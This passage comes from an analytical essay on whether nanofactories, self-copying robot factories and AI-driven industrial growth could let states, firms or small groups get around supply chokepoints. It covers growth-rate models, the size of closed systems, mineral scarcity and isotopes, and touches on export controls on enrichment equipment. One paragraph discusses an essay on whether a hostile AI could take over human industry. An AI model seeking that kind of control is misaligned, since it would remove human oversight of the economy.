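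Drexler has a good answer for some of these products, because a factory can match what a product does without copying it. He told Open Philanthropy that Intel's latest processor in 2015 used about a third of all non-radioactive elements, but manufacturers chose many of them to suit the way they make chips. Some layers stop neighbouring materials from mixing at high temperatures, and manufacturers use complicated solders because they melt easily. A factory that placed atoms directly could leave much of this out. Likewise, a motor with coils of conducting carbon could do without permanent magnets.

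Food has no such substitute, and a drug usually has to be the exact molecule. This hardly matters for chokepoints, since governments do not restrain weapons programmes by withholding common drugs. A small actor needs a much narrower range of products than "almost anything", and some of those products may become possible early. The rotor of a uranium centrifuge is a light, stiff and very strong tube, and some existing rotors use carbon fibre. A factory limited to diamond-like solids might therefore weaken controls on enrichment equipment well before it could make a chip, though its owner would still have to get the centrifuge's other parts elsewhere.

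### What the forecasts assumed

In June 2015, Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing (APM) was feasible even in principle. Of the people it interviewed, Drexler and Phoenix had the shortest timelines. They thought APM powerful enough to change society might arrive within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to the foundation, thought it was further off. Even Drexler had said in January 2015 that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years.

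The ten years ended in 2025. The optimists' forecast depended on investment and agreement that never came, so it remains untested, while Drexler's unconditional expectation was correct. Jones was also right when he called a 15-year timeline "simply not credible" under his *Six challenges* post. The Nanofactory Collaboration was less accurate. By titotal's account, it planned to have mastered mass parallel assembly by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

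Later guesses were more cautious, including Snodin's 4–5% chance by 2040 in the 80,000 Hours profile. In 2023, titotal guessed it would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it happens at all.

All these judgements predate the experiments of 2025 and 2026, which should shorten the expected timelines a little. The experiments showed that the first reactions can work in practice, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before. But they also give some idea of the pace. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. CBN's project, with a planned budget of about that size, has produced a handful of reactions in seven years.

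Chip-making could also reach atomic precision. In 2006 the National Research Council calculated that if the smallest feature manufacturers can print kept halving every five years or so, the industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. The committee did not treat this as a prediction, and printing flat patterns on silicon is far short of building a nanofactory. By this calculation, even steady progress on a familiar and heavily funded technology would take decades to reach the atomic scale.

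### What AI might change

Work that would take sixty years at the current rate of research could take much less time if AI speeds up research. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they begin inventing new technologies on their own. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, quotes this forecast and separates it into two claims. The first is that AI would improve extremely fast once it had automated its own research, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant workers could then build almost any technology within a couple of years. That depends on how hard the technology is, which almost nobody has tried to estimate.

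Epoch AI wants researchers to define a particular technology, state how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimate how long those AIs would take to develop it. Such exercises have succeeded before. In a 1903 paper, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and a rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples because they came true. The National Research Council had compared Drexler's work to the same paper, and the comparison supports both sides of the argument because the calculation was right but the engineering took four decades.

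Epoch AI leaves open what would hold the AIs back, but titotal points to the experiments. Accurate quantum simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and because they rely on approximations, somebody still has to test the results. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what went wrong. Robots might take over this work, but someone would first have to build the robotic laboratory by ordinary means. A commenter on titotal's essay replied that an AI could easily wait a few weeks or even months, and that almost unlimited intellectual labour would let researchers try far more ideas. AI has become much more capable since 2023, so titotal's remarks about theory look dated, though the remarks about laboratories have held up better.

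A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how much depends on the physical work. If thinking and calculation take up a share p of a project, and AI makes that share s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If physical work takes up half the time, even infinitely fast thinking would only cut titotal's 60 years to 30. Finishing in two years would require physical work to take up no more than a thirtieth of the original 60 years.

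The formula assumes that the amount of physical work stays the same and that researchers don't do more of it in parallel. AI could change both. Cowie and colleagues had to find out by experiment which of two nearly equal bonds would break, because their model could not predict it. A better method of calculation might have predicted it, and AI could well find one. AI could also run many microscopes in parallel, though each would still need a clean crystal, a good vacuum and tool molecules that a chemist or a robot had made in a flask.

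CBN's record allows a very rough estimate of the kind Epoch AI wants. Since the Canadian government announced its grant in 2019, the company has reported about five kinds of operation. At that rate, the 65 reaction sequences that the Nanofactory Collaboration calculated for diamond and graphene would take about 90 years. A hundred laboratories of the same quality could finish them in about a year if the work divided perfectly, but some reactions need the products of others. Later reactions may go faster, though, since the first few probably took the longest because the company had to invent the method as well. The estimate leaves out the pumps, motors and assembly lines, which nobody has begun to build.

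On these figures, a year or two looks very fast but not absurd for a project with a hundred or more automated laboratories. Only a major state or a leading company could pay for that many, so a small actor is unlikely to build the first nanofactory, though it might get hold of a later one. An automated project like this might give outsiders only months of warning. The specialists who told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that a close observer would see dangerous capabilities coming were thinking of research at a human pace.

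## Could ordinary factories that copy themselves do the same job?

The self-replicating factory avoids the untested chemistry of the nanofactory, and its theory is older. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Everyday experience suggests not, since a car plant is far more complicated than a car. Von Neumann showed that it is possible in principle with four components:

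1. A constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it.
2. A copier, which duplicates descriptions.
3. A controller, which switches the constructor and copier on and off.
4. A description of the constructor, copier and controller.

The constructor follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the machine copies the description as well as following it, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, though biologists did not yet know this when von Neumann gave his lectures.

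This solved the problem of how to organise self-copying, but not how to supply the parts. In one version, von Neumann's machine floated among loose parts and picked out the ones it needed. The version he worked out fully was a pattern on a grid of squares. Konrad Zuse, who built the first programmable digital computer in 1941, wanted something more practical, a tool factory that could make its own essential parts. Freitas and Merkle quote his recollection that the idea met "complete opposition".

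Industry has since come close to building the machine that floats among loose parts. In 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million plant in which robots made other robots with almost no human help. The plant failed commercially and closed, but in 1998 Fanuc opened another, where a two-armed robot assembles smaller robots. Freitas and Merkle count the robots there as self-replicating, "given parts", which other factories still have to make.

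### The last few percent

In the summer of 1980, a group at the University of Santa Clara spent ten weeks studying missions that NASA might automate. One was a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land there, process the local soil and grow into a full factory. The Moon is a demanding place to test closure, the share of a system's needs that it can meet itself, because anything the factory couldn't make would have to come from Earth, about 380,000 kilometres away.

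For closure, the factory must be able to make every item in it (qualitative closure) and enough of each (quantitative closure). If it can make only half as many bearings in a year as a copy requires, copying itself will take two years. The group thought nine elements, most of them common in lunar soil, would be enough for the structural parts. Closure was harder to show for parts than for materials, because a proof would have required a list of every part in the factory, down to the screws and washers. The group settled for arguing that a simple set of machines could plausibly make them. It also acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a fully autonomous system.

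In the same year, *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA technical report by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, set out a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate such machines. NASA never carried it out.

The National Space Society published a design for a different space factory that would not copy itself, and the design shows which items are hardest to make locally. The factory would take in about 148,000 tons of material, with only 4,900 tons (3.3%) coming from Earth. These imports include parts for power converters and klystrons (vacuum tubes that generate microwaves). They also include 21 tons of dopants, about one part in 7,000 of the total material. Dopants are elements added to silicon in trace amounts, and without them the factory's silicon would be useless for electronics.

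RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that makes some of its own parts, has the same limitation. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005, and in 2008 one printer produced the plastic parts for another. Early models could print roughly half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Their owners bought the motors, metal rods, bearings and electronics, which enthusiasts call "vitamins" because the machine needs them but cannot make them. A person also had to assemble the copy.

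The vitamins are difficult to make because each requires its own chain of special equipment. A motor needs thin insulated wire and carefully shaped magnetic steel. Bearing balls must be round to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre, and the machines that grind them need very good bearings themselves. Chips need extremely pure chemicals, clean rooms and thousands of processing steps. Each machine added to make a missing part contains new parts that the factory must also make. The final few percent of closure can therefore require more equipment than all the rest.

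If a system has closure c by mass, each ton of imported parts supports

1 ÷ (1 − c)

tons of new machinery. This is 10 tons at 90% closure, 25 at 96% and 100 at 99%. A supplier's sales shrink as closure rises, but the supplier can still stop all growth by refusing to sell, once the owner has used up any stockpile. At 96% closure, a 100-ton factory would need four tons of imports for each copy. A small actor might smuggle or hoard that much, especially if the parts were small and light.

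### Two rough estimates

In May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimated how quickly industry as a whole could copy itself if AI and robots replaced all its workers. They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold: roughly twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. In the second, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. The third is nanotechnology. They used two methods to estimate that speed at the start of the robot stage.

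One way to estimate how fast factories could copy themselves is to compare their value with the value of what they produce. US manufacturers in 2022 had about $2.10 of physical capital for every dollar of value they added that year. If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Running factories day and night would shorten this time, but complex factories take time to build, which would lengthen it. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman management could also speed up the process by a factor of two to four, and they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

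The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did the work of six manual workers, each earning $40,000 a year, would take about five months. But making the robots would require new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then cut it to about one year because AI would remove the cost of human planning and design.

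One raw estimate of the doubling time was two years and the other was five months, and adjustments brought both to about one year. Their agreement is weak evidence, because most of the adjustments are guesses. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this, and claim only that the doubling time is closer to a year than to a month or a decade. They expect it to fall later, perhaps to days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats.

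### Growth as an eigenvalue

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made a much more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder starts from US government tables of what 398 industries bought from one another in 2017, and adds data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast these wear out.

To see how the calculation works, imagine an economy that makes only steel and machines. Each machine can either produce 10 tons of steel a year or build two machines a year, using 10 tons of steel for each. If half of the machines make steel, they produce only enough for the number of machines to grow by 50% a year, and half of the machine-building capacity is unused. If two-thirds make steel, they produce exactly what the others need, and the number of machines grows by about 67% a year, the fastest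 rate this economy can sustain.

At this split, both parts of the economy grow at the same rate and their proportions never change. Mathematicians call such a set of proportions an eigenvector, and the associated growth rate comes from its eigenvalue. Binder looks for the equivalent proportions among 398 industries. With all output reinvested, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists each industry's output. Ax is the material that production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Only one set of proportions lets every industry keep growing together at the maximum rate. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g. Economists call g the von Neumann growth rate, after the same von Neumann.

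Binder then replaces labour with robots and computing and adds other costs one at a time. The table gives the annual growth rate for three patterns of factory use.

| Costs included | Current hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
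| Plus delays in building | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Plus consumption by people | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to run somewhere between wartime hours and every hour of the week. If all output were reinvested, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, doubling in 1.2 years at wartime hours and in about nine months running nonstop. If people consumed part of the output, those doubling times would rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

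These rates describe an economy that already has the mix of industries that grows fastest. The United States is far from that mix, in which machinery would make up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% now. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double from today's level, and another two to double again. Rivals would therefore have more warning during the first doubling than the headline figure suggests.

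### What the result depends on

Binder's most important assumption is full automation, with AI that can do all human work and robots it can control. In his central case, robots cost $30,000 each, work around the clock and pay for themselves in about six weeks. He also uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth at wartime hours falls by less than half, from 0.79 to 0.46 a year before the later costs. But Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold test covers only part of it. Binder has said that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a good deal, though he expects computing costs to fall quickly.

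Some tasks might resist automation. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, growth accelerates remarkably slowly as automation spreads, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. Binder answers that workers freed from other tasks could take over the remaining ones. If people were still necessary for one task in 20, output could grow about twentyfold before workers ran short. This is a good answer for a whole country, provided that workers can learn the remaining tasks, but it works less well for a small group, which has no large workforce to redeploy and would have to hire outsiders.

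Delays also slow growth. If buildings came into use two years after work on them began, growth at wartime hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, even with no other delays. Binder assumes an average delay of six months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries would slow growth to 0.45, while poorer metal ores would slow it much less.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Binder assumes no new technology, and the production methods in the tables suited human workers at human wages. In a later part of the series, Binder removes offices and other things that only people need, and lets industries return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. If robot labour were nearly free, a steel mill from 1947 might be a better choice than a modern one. These changes raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

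Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, but the calculation does estimate the physical limit, which is high enough that slow growth would need another explanation, such as incomplete automation or a political decision.

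### Are chips the bottleneck?

An AI engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States argues the opposite in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. A leading-edge plant costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each weighs about 180 tons, costs about $300 million and takes months to assemble. Its specialised parts come from suppliers with limits of their own.

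The chips are also slow to make. Silicon can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and a change at one step may cause defects hundreds of steps later. Engineers cannot yet predict these defects reliably, so they must make real chips, find the faults and try again. The plants are already highly automated, which leaves little for humanoid robots to speed up. The engineer guesses that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip production from 14% a year to about 17–18% over the next two or three years. At 18%, production takes more than four years to double.

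Binder doubts that chips would hold back the wider economy. They account for a small share of the equipment it needs, and investors can make up for long delays by starting more plants earlier. He gives a formula for a simple economy in which all new equipment arrives after a delay of τ years:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

where r is the growth rate without the delay. If r is 1 and everything takes two years to arrive, g is about 0.43, which still means a doubling every 20 months or so. But Binder admits that he has not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his data.

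The two estimates are for different situations. The engineer starts with today's suppliers and considers mostly what faster thinking would change over the next two or three years. Binder describes an economy that has already shifted its investment towards whatever limits growth. Chip production could therefore grow at 18% a year for a while and much faster later. No one has tried investing ten times as much in ASML's suppliers, so the engineer's figure doesn't show what that would do. I would be surprised if delays alone kept a fully automated country from expanding chip production, but the first few years could well be slow.

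An industry's share of spending is the wrong measure for finding chokepoints, though. Lithography machines are a tiny part of the world's equipment by value, but nobody can currently make leading-edge chips in quantity without them. An economy could be 99% self-sufficient by value and still depend entirely on ASML for the machines to make those chips.

### How small can a closed system be?

Binder's equation doesn't show whether ordinary factories that copy themselves could do the same job, because it gives the same growth rate for an economy of any size. If one set of outputs satisfies the equation, so does another with every output a million times smaller. An economy the size of a garden shed would therefore double as fast as the United States. The equation assumes that an industry can shrink without becoming less efficient. This is reasonable for a country, but it fails for a shed because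 some equipment, such as a lithography machine, can't be bought in millionths.

The price of a chip plant gives a very rough idea of the system's scale. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, electronics makes up 6.4% of output. If a $10 billion chip plant made up the same share of the system's equipment, the whole system would be worth about $160 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because electronics includes much more than chips and the system must also make the lithography machines. It could be lower if the owner left some equipment idle or used older chips that are easier to make. But older chips do less computing for the same power and material, and a factory without workers needs a lot of computing.

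Designs for smaller systems are usually small because they leave out the hardest parts. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) proposes an "Autofac", a small machine shop with a robot as its machinist. He takes a shop that weighs 6,250 kilograms and fills 125 cubic metres, and shrinks every dimension fivefold, so that it weighs 50 kilograms and fits in a cubic metre. Most machining is about five times faster at that scale, though ovens and electric motors do not follow this rule. With this and other savings, Feynman calculates a doubling time of about five weeks. The shop would still bring in steel and the more complex components, such as electronics.

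A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an essay on self-replicating machines, thinks a full-sized machine shop would take about five years to copy everything in it except electronics, some tool materials and perhaps bearings, with much of the time spent on dull work such as making screws. That is about 50 times as long as Feynman's figure. A robot working day and night on smaller parts would close some of the gap, but nobody has run the experiment.

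Larger designs are also untested. A workshop described in the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* proposed a 37-ton lunar installation that could copy its main machines in 90 days. Its processing plant would produce only 23 tons of aluminium, iron and silicon in that time, so the copy could hardly include everything. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* calls compact self-replicating machines "poorly characterized as a field of engineering" and attributes this partly to a "giggle factor" that discourages people from studying them. More than 40 years after the NASA study, the minimum size of a closed system is still unknown.

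### A state, a firm and a small group

A large industrial state has the best chance of making everything its factories need to copy themselves, because it already has mines, power stations, land and thousands of suppliers. But no state makes everything that leading-edge chips require. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries that share the work. It suggests that if AI improved the whole industrial base, power would spread more widely, and China and the Gulf states might play a large part. Binder thinks an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, because many countries have enough raw materials. A middle-sized state would still have to import its first robots, chips and chip-making machines. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell them then, but their influence would fade as the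 state learned to make its own.

Some technology companies now invest more than $100 billion a year, so one of them could plausibly pay for a system of the size estimated above. It would still need land, power, minerals and permission to build, all of which some government could restrict. Firms also have good reasons to specialise. Samsung makes leading-edge chips but buys its lithography machines from ASML, and a firm that tried to make both, along with its own steel and electricity, would be entering several of the world's hardest industries at once.

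A small group could own something like Feynman's workshop. It would depend on bought motors, bearings and simple chips, but these are not chokepoints, because many companies sell them for ordinary uses. The workshop could copy itself and make large numbers of machined metal parts, perhaps including some that governments now control. The group would therefore escape some controls on manufactured equipment long before the workshop reached closure. The workshop could not make advanced AI chips, so controls on leading-edge chips would hold.

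*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the dispute over molecular machines makes little practical difference. According to the essay, robot factories that copy themselves are obviously possible and would have much the same consequences as nanotechnology. The essay is mainly about whether a hostile AI could replace human industry. The argument is quite strong for that case, because an AI in control of a country's factories would not need them to be small enough for a desk. It also holds for a state that wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers and can wait several years.

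The argument fails for small groups. Another commenter on the essay points out that it matters whether the machine can work in a closet or needs mines, factories and ships. Bacteria show that a self-copying system can be tiny, but they use molecular machines, so they are evidence for something closer to Drexler's route than to a miniature version of an ordinary factory. The essay proposes an engineered organism as a compromise, with plans for power stations and chip plants in its DNA. It notes that a gram of DNA can hold about 215 petabytes of data, which would supply von Neumann's description. But the organism would still have to grow large enough to build the chip plant, with all its pure chemicals and precise optics. If Drexler is right, a small group might eventually do all of this with a machine it could hide in a house; otherwise, it would probably need an industrial district.

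## What would stay scarce even with a perfect fabricator?

Even if a small group had a machine that worked as well as Drexler hopes, and every design file it wanted, the machine could only rearrange the atoms put into it. Foresight Institute's *What sort of abundance will nanotechnology bring?* gives the example that it could turn any cheap source of carbon into diamonds but could make gold only from gold. The same limit applies to cleaning up toxic waste. According to Foresight Institute's *Restoring the Environment*, a machine could rebuild most of this waste into something harmless because its atoms are harmless, but lead and mercury are toxic as elements.

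A perfect fabricator would end only the scarcity that comes from how atoms are arranged. An input could still be scarce because of the elements in it, or because it needs a particular isotope (a version of an element with a certain number of neutrons). Making anything would also still take energy, and land on which to collect the energy and get rid of the heat.

### Arrangements

Lithography machines, precision bearings, high-strength carbon fibre and leading-edge chips are scarce because few firms know how to make them. The atoms in them are cheap. An AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars contains a few grams of silicon, worth about a cent. A fabricator would remove this kind of scarcity for anything it had the tools and reactions to make.

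Many manufactured goods also contain small amounts of rarer elements. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* predicts that molecular manufacturing will do without them, though traces might be useful. Controlling the supply of an element is a weak way to limit production when each product needs only a trace. If each chip needed a milligram of some rare metal, one kilogram would be enough for a million chips, and a person could carry that in a coat pocket. Rare elements are a more serious obstacle when a product needs them in bulk, as the strongest permanent magnets do.

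### Ore grade and the mineralogical barrier

Ordinary rock contains every natural element, but most only in tiny amounts. *Earth resources* (Skinner, 1979) reports that nine elements make up 99% of the Earth's crust by weight and the other 79 make up the remaining 1%. Miners therefore look for places where geological processes happen to have concentrated the metal they want. An ore's grade is the share of that metal in the rock.

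The difficulty depends on the metal's chemical form as well as its grade. Atoms of a scarce metal can often replace common atoms in a crystal if they have a similar size and electric charge. Lead atoms, for instance, replace potassium atoms in mica and feldspar. Lead makes up about 0.001% of the crust, and even in rock with 20 times that concentration, it still fits into those common minerals. A separate lead mineral forms only when there is more lead than they can hold. For most metals this happens at around 0.1%, but it varies a good deal. Gallium is twice as abundant as lead, yet its own minerals are among the rarest because it replaces aluminium so easily.

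When a metal has its own mineral, extraction is fairly easy. The miner crushes the rock, separates the valuable grains and throws the rest away, so the smelter handles only a rich concentrate. If the metal is scattered through common minerals, there are no valuable grains to separate, so the miner has to break those minerals down chemically. Skinner calls the resulting jump in energy use the mineralogical barrier.

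Skinner estimated how much more energy it would take to extract copper from common rock than from ore, using an existing process for extracting aluminium from clay as a basis. At a grade of 0.1%, a kilogram of copper would take about 580 megajoules from a sulfide ore and 5,700 from mica-bearing rock. The actual increase is larger because ordinary rock contains much less than 0.1% copper. At 0.01%, a kilogram from mica-bearing rock would take about 56,000 megajoules, roughly a hundred times as much as from the poorest usable sulfide ore. Skinner calls the estimate for mica-bearing rock optimistic because it assumes that no copper is lost and no waste rock has to be cleared first.

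Skinner roughly estimated that only about 0.001% to 0.01% of each scarce metal in the crust is in ore minerals. *Long-term adequacy of metal resources* (1977), from the US Geological Survey, had also warned that most of the metal in the crust may be bound in silicates.

Skinner expected the world to run into these limits during the following century. So far there is little sign of this in prices, which by 1997 had generally fallen for 25 years. But ore grades have fallen too. According to Binder, average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper, close to the barrier, and would need roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal.

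An element can be scarce for the world economy and still be useless as a chokepoint against a small group, which would need little of it. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, or about 100 kilograms for every person alive, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. A group that wanted a tonne could buy scrap cable, which is far richer in copper than any ore.

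### Copper from ordinary rock

Molecular machines might get round the barrier altogether. *Implications of Molecular Nanotechnology for Space Resources* (Gillett, 1997) argues that separating elements is expensive only because present methods are crude. Smelters heat huge quantities of material until parts of it melt or boil, whereas living things separate substances one molecule at a time, without heating them. Plants take carbon dioxide from air at a concentration of a few hundred parts per million, and diatoms, which are microscopic algae, build their shells from silica dissolved in seawater at about 2.5 parts per million.

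Gillett's argument rests on the entropy of mixing, a measure of how much disorder there is in a mixture. The least energy that any process needs to separate a dilute substance is approximately

energy per mole = RT × ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and x is the substance's share of the atoms. Average crustal rock contains about 60 parts per million of copper by weight. Copper atoms are about three times as heavy as the average atom in rock, so this is about one atom in 50,000. At room temperature RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, and the natural logarithm of 50,000 is 10.8. The minimum is therefore about 27 kilojoules for a mole of copper, which weighs 63.5 grams, or about 0.4 megajoules per kilogram. Binder puts present-day copper production at about 37 megajoules per kilogram, starting from ore some 80 times richer.

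Because of the logarithm, dilution adds little to the minimum. If the rock contained a hundredth as much copper, the minimum would rise by only about 0.2 megajoules per kilogram. The amount of rock, however, rises in direct proportion to the dilution. At 60 parts per million, a kilogram of copper requires

1 kg ÷ 0.00006 ≈ 17,000 kg

or about 17 tonnes of rock, even if the process recovers every copper atom. Somebody has to dig it up, open up its crystals and put what is left somewhere.

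Freitas did a similar calculation for gold in *Tangible Nanomoney* (2000). He imagined a 10-kilogram desktop refinery that sorts the atoms in ordinary rock, which contains about three parts per billion of gold. It would process about 16,000 tons of rock a year, draw a megawatt of power and produce about one troy ounce of gold. That gold was then worth about $300, and the electricity would have cost $900,000. The price of gold has risen since, but by far less than the factor of 3,000 needed to cover that electricity bill. The assumed speed is also extremely optimistic, since the machine would have to process its own weight in rock in less than half a minute.

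Freitas assumed the refinery would give off at least 3 megajoules of heat per kilogram of rock. Applying that figure to copper gives a very different result from Gillett's minimum.

| Way of getting a kilogram of copper | Energy (megajoules) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal separation from average rock | 0.4 | Formula from Gillett |
| Present-day mining and refining of ore | 37 | Binder |
| Mining average rock and concentrating the mica in it, without extracting the copper | 5,200 | Skinner, scaled to 60 parts per million |
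| Sorting all the atoms in average rock | 50,000 | Heat per kilogram of rock from *Tangible Nanomoney* |
| Extracting copper from average rock by ordinary chemistry | 94,000 | Skinner, scaled to 60 parts per million |

A machine that spends energy on every atom of rock would hardly do better than a chemical plant. To get near the ideal figure, it would have to spend energy only on the copper. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) proposes doing this with a cascade much like the one that would purify a nanofactory's feedstock, wasting very little energy at each stage. This could work well once the copper is in solution. Gillett's diatoms have the same advantage, because the silica they use has already dissolved and the sea carries it to them.

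Copper inside a mica crystal has to be freed chemically. Skinner's figures imply that this takes about 16 megajoules per kilogram of mica, but they describe an industrial process of the 1970s, not a physical limit. Rock weathers naturally, and molecular tools might extract metals from it with much less energy than Skinner assumed. They would not reduce the energy needed for digging and grinding, which in the table is about 140 times the total energy needed to produce copper today. An owner could avoid most of the grinding by starting with soft clay. *Trace Elements Anomalous Concentrations in Building Materials* gives a typical copper content of 40 to 60 parts per million for clay rocks, so each kilogram of copper would still require 17 to 25 tonnes of clay.

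Molecular sorting would be much more useful for waste. Gillett expects the first customers to be factories that must remove metals from their waste water, and thinks the metals will become worth selling as costs fall. Mine tailings, the finely ground rock left over from mining, could also become a raw material. People could then get scarce elements from many more places, which would make these elements harder to control.

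The effect could be strongest for the rare earths, a group of chemically similar metals used in magnets and catalysts. *Seven chemical separations to change the world* says the difficulty in producing them economically is separation, not availability, since most are more plentiful in the crust than gold, silver, platinum or mercury. Better sorting would therefore weaken the position of the few countries that refine them, but it would not make every rare earth plentiful. Dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Because rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, a producer may have to mine and process 50 to 100 times the mass of dysprosium it wants, by Binder's estimate.

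Gold takes much less digging to obtain where nature has concentrated it. In average rock, a kilogram of gold is spread through about 320,000 tonnes. Nassar, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Rock-to-Metal Ratio*, found that mines move roughly 100 to 1,000 tonnes of rock for each kilogram of precious metals such as gold. Someone who controls the good deposits therefore controls something valuable, even if ordinary soil also contains a little gold.

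### Doing without the scarce element

The easiest way around a shortage is often to use a different material. Aluminium has 61% of copper's electrical conductivity and less than a third of its density, so an aluminium wire carrying the same current needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable for most industrial purposes. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, so it is unlikely to run out.

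Drexler and Pamlin think a molecular factory could go much further. Carbon fibre and tough ceramics could replace structural metals, and carbon, silicon, oxygen, aluminium and a few other common elements could do most of the jobs that now need copper, nickel, cobalt or gallium. They also suggest replacing copper wires with "quantum wires" that conduct better, but that idea is more speculative than switching to aluminium.

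This kind of substitution replaces a scarce element with a more difficult arrangement, which a fabricator is well suited to making. Large electric motors use magnetic forces, and the best ones need strong magnets made with rare earths. At very small scales, electrostatic forces, the attraction between electric charges, work better. A fabricator could therefore build a motor from huge numbers of tiny electrostatic ones and leave out the magnets. Today no factory could assemble such a motor at a sensible price, so manufacturers buy rare earths.

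Drexler and Pamlin concede that substitution is harder where a product depends on unusual electron behaviour, as in superconductors, semiconductors, phosphors and magnets. Sometimes a different device will do the same job, such as a light-emitting diode that produces the right colour directly and needs no phosphor to convert its light. At other times the designer might have to accept a worse product, such as a ferrite magnet, which stores about a tenth as much energy as a rare-earth magnet.

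A fabricator could also use less of an element that it can't replace. Platinum is a good catalyst, but much of the platinum in today's catalysts is placed where it can't catalyze anything, and some wears away. Drexler and Pamlin calculate that one gram of platinum, in molecular machines running a million cycles a second, could process about ten million tons of product a year. A customer who needed only one gram, less than many wedding rings contain, would depend little on a supplier who controlled all the world's platinum mines.

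Skinner was more pessimistic about machines without scarce metals. The earlier article *Second iron age ahead* argues that limits on elements matter more than energy shortages, because people could use little of the available energy without metals. This is true of present-day machines. But if working machines can be built mostly of carbon and silicon, the argument is much weaker, since both elements are plentiful.

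### Isotopes

Isotopes are a much firmer limit. Isotopes of the same element differ only in the nucleus, so they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A molecular tool that selects uranium by its size and bonding would accept any uranium atom.

Nuclear weapons and reactors depend on what happens inside the nucleus, and a fabricator only rearranges whole atoms. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A fabricator fed with natural uranium would build its product from both, in the same proportions. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, and people make it through nuclear reactions in reactors, which a fabricator could not replace by rearranging atoms.

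Common materials can't substitute for uranium-235, because no arrangement of common atoms will reproduce its nucleus. Aluminium can replace copper in a wire because the wire only has to conduct electricity.

The element uranium is less scarce than people often assume. Skinner names it as one of the metals that often form their own minerals at concentrations well below 0.1%, because few common crystals have room for its atoms. Natural processes have therefore already done much of the concentrating. Separating the isotopes is the hard part, and a fabricator could help only indirectly, by making the equipment.

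### Energy that has to pay for itself

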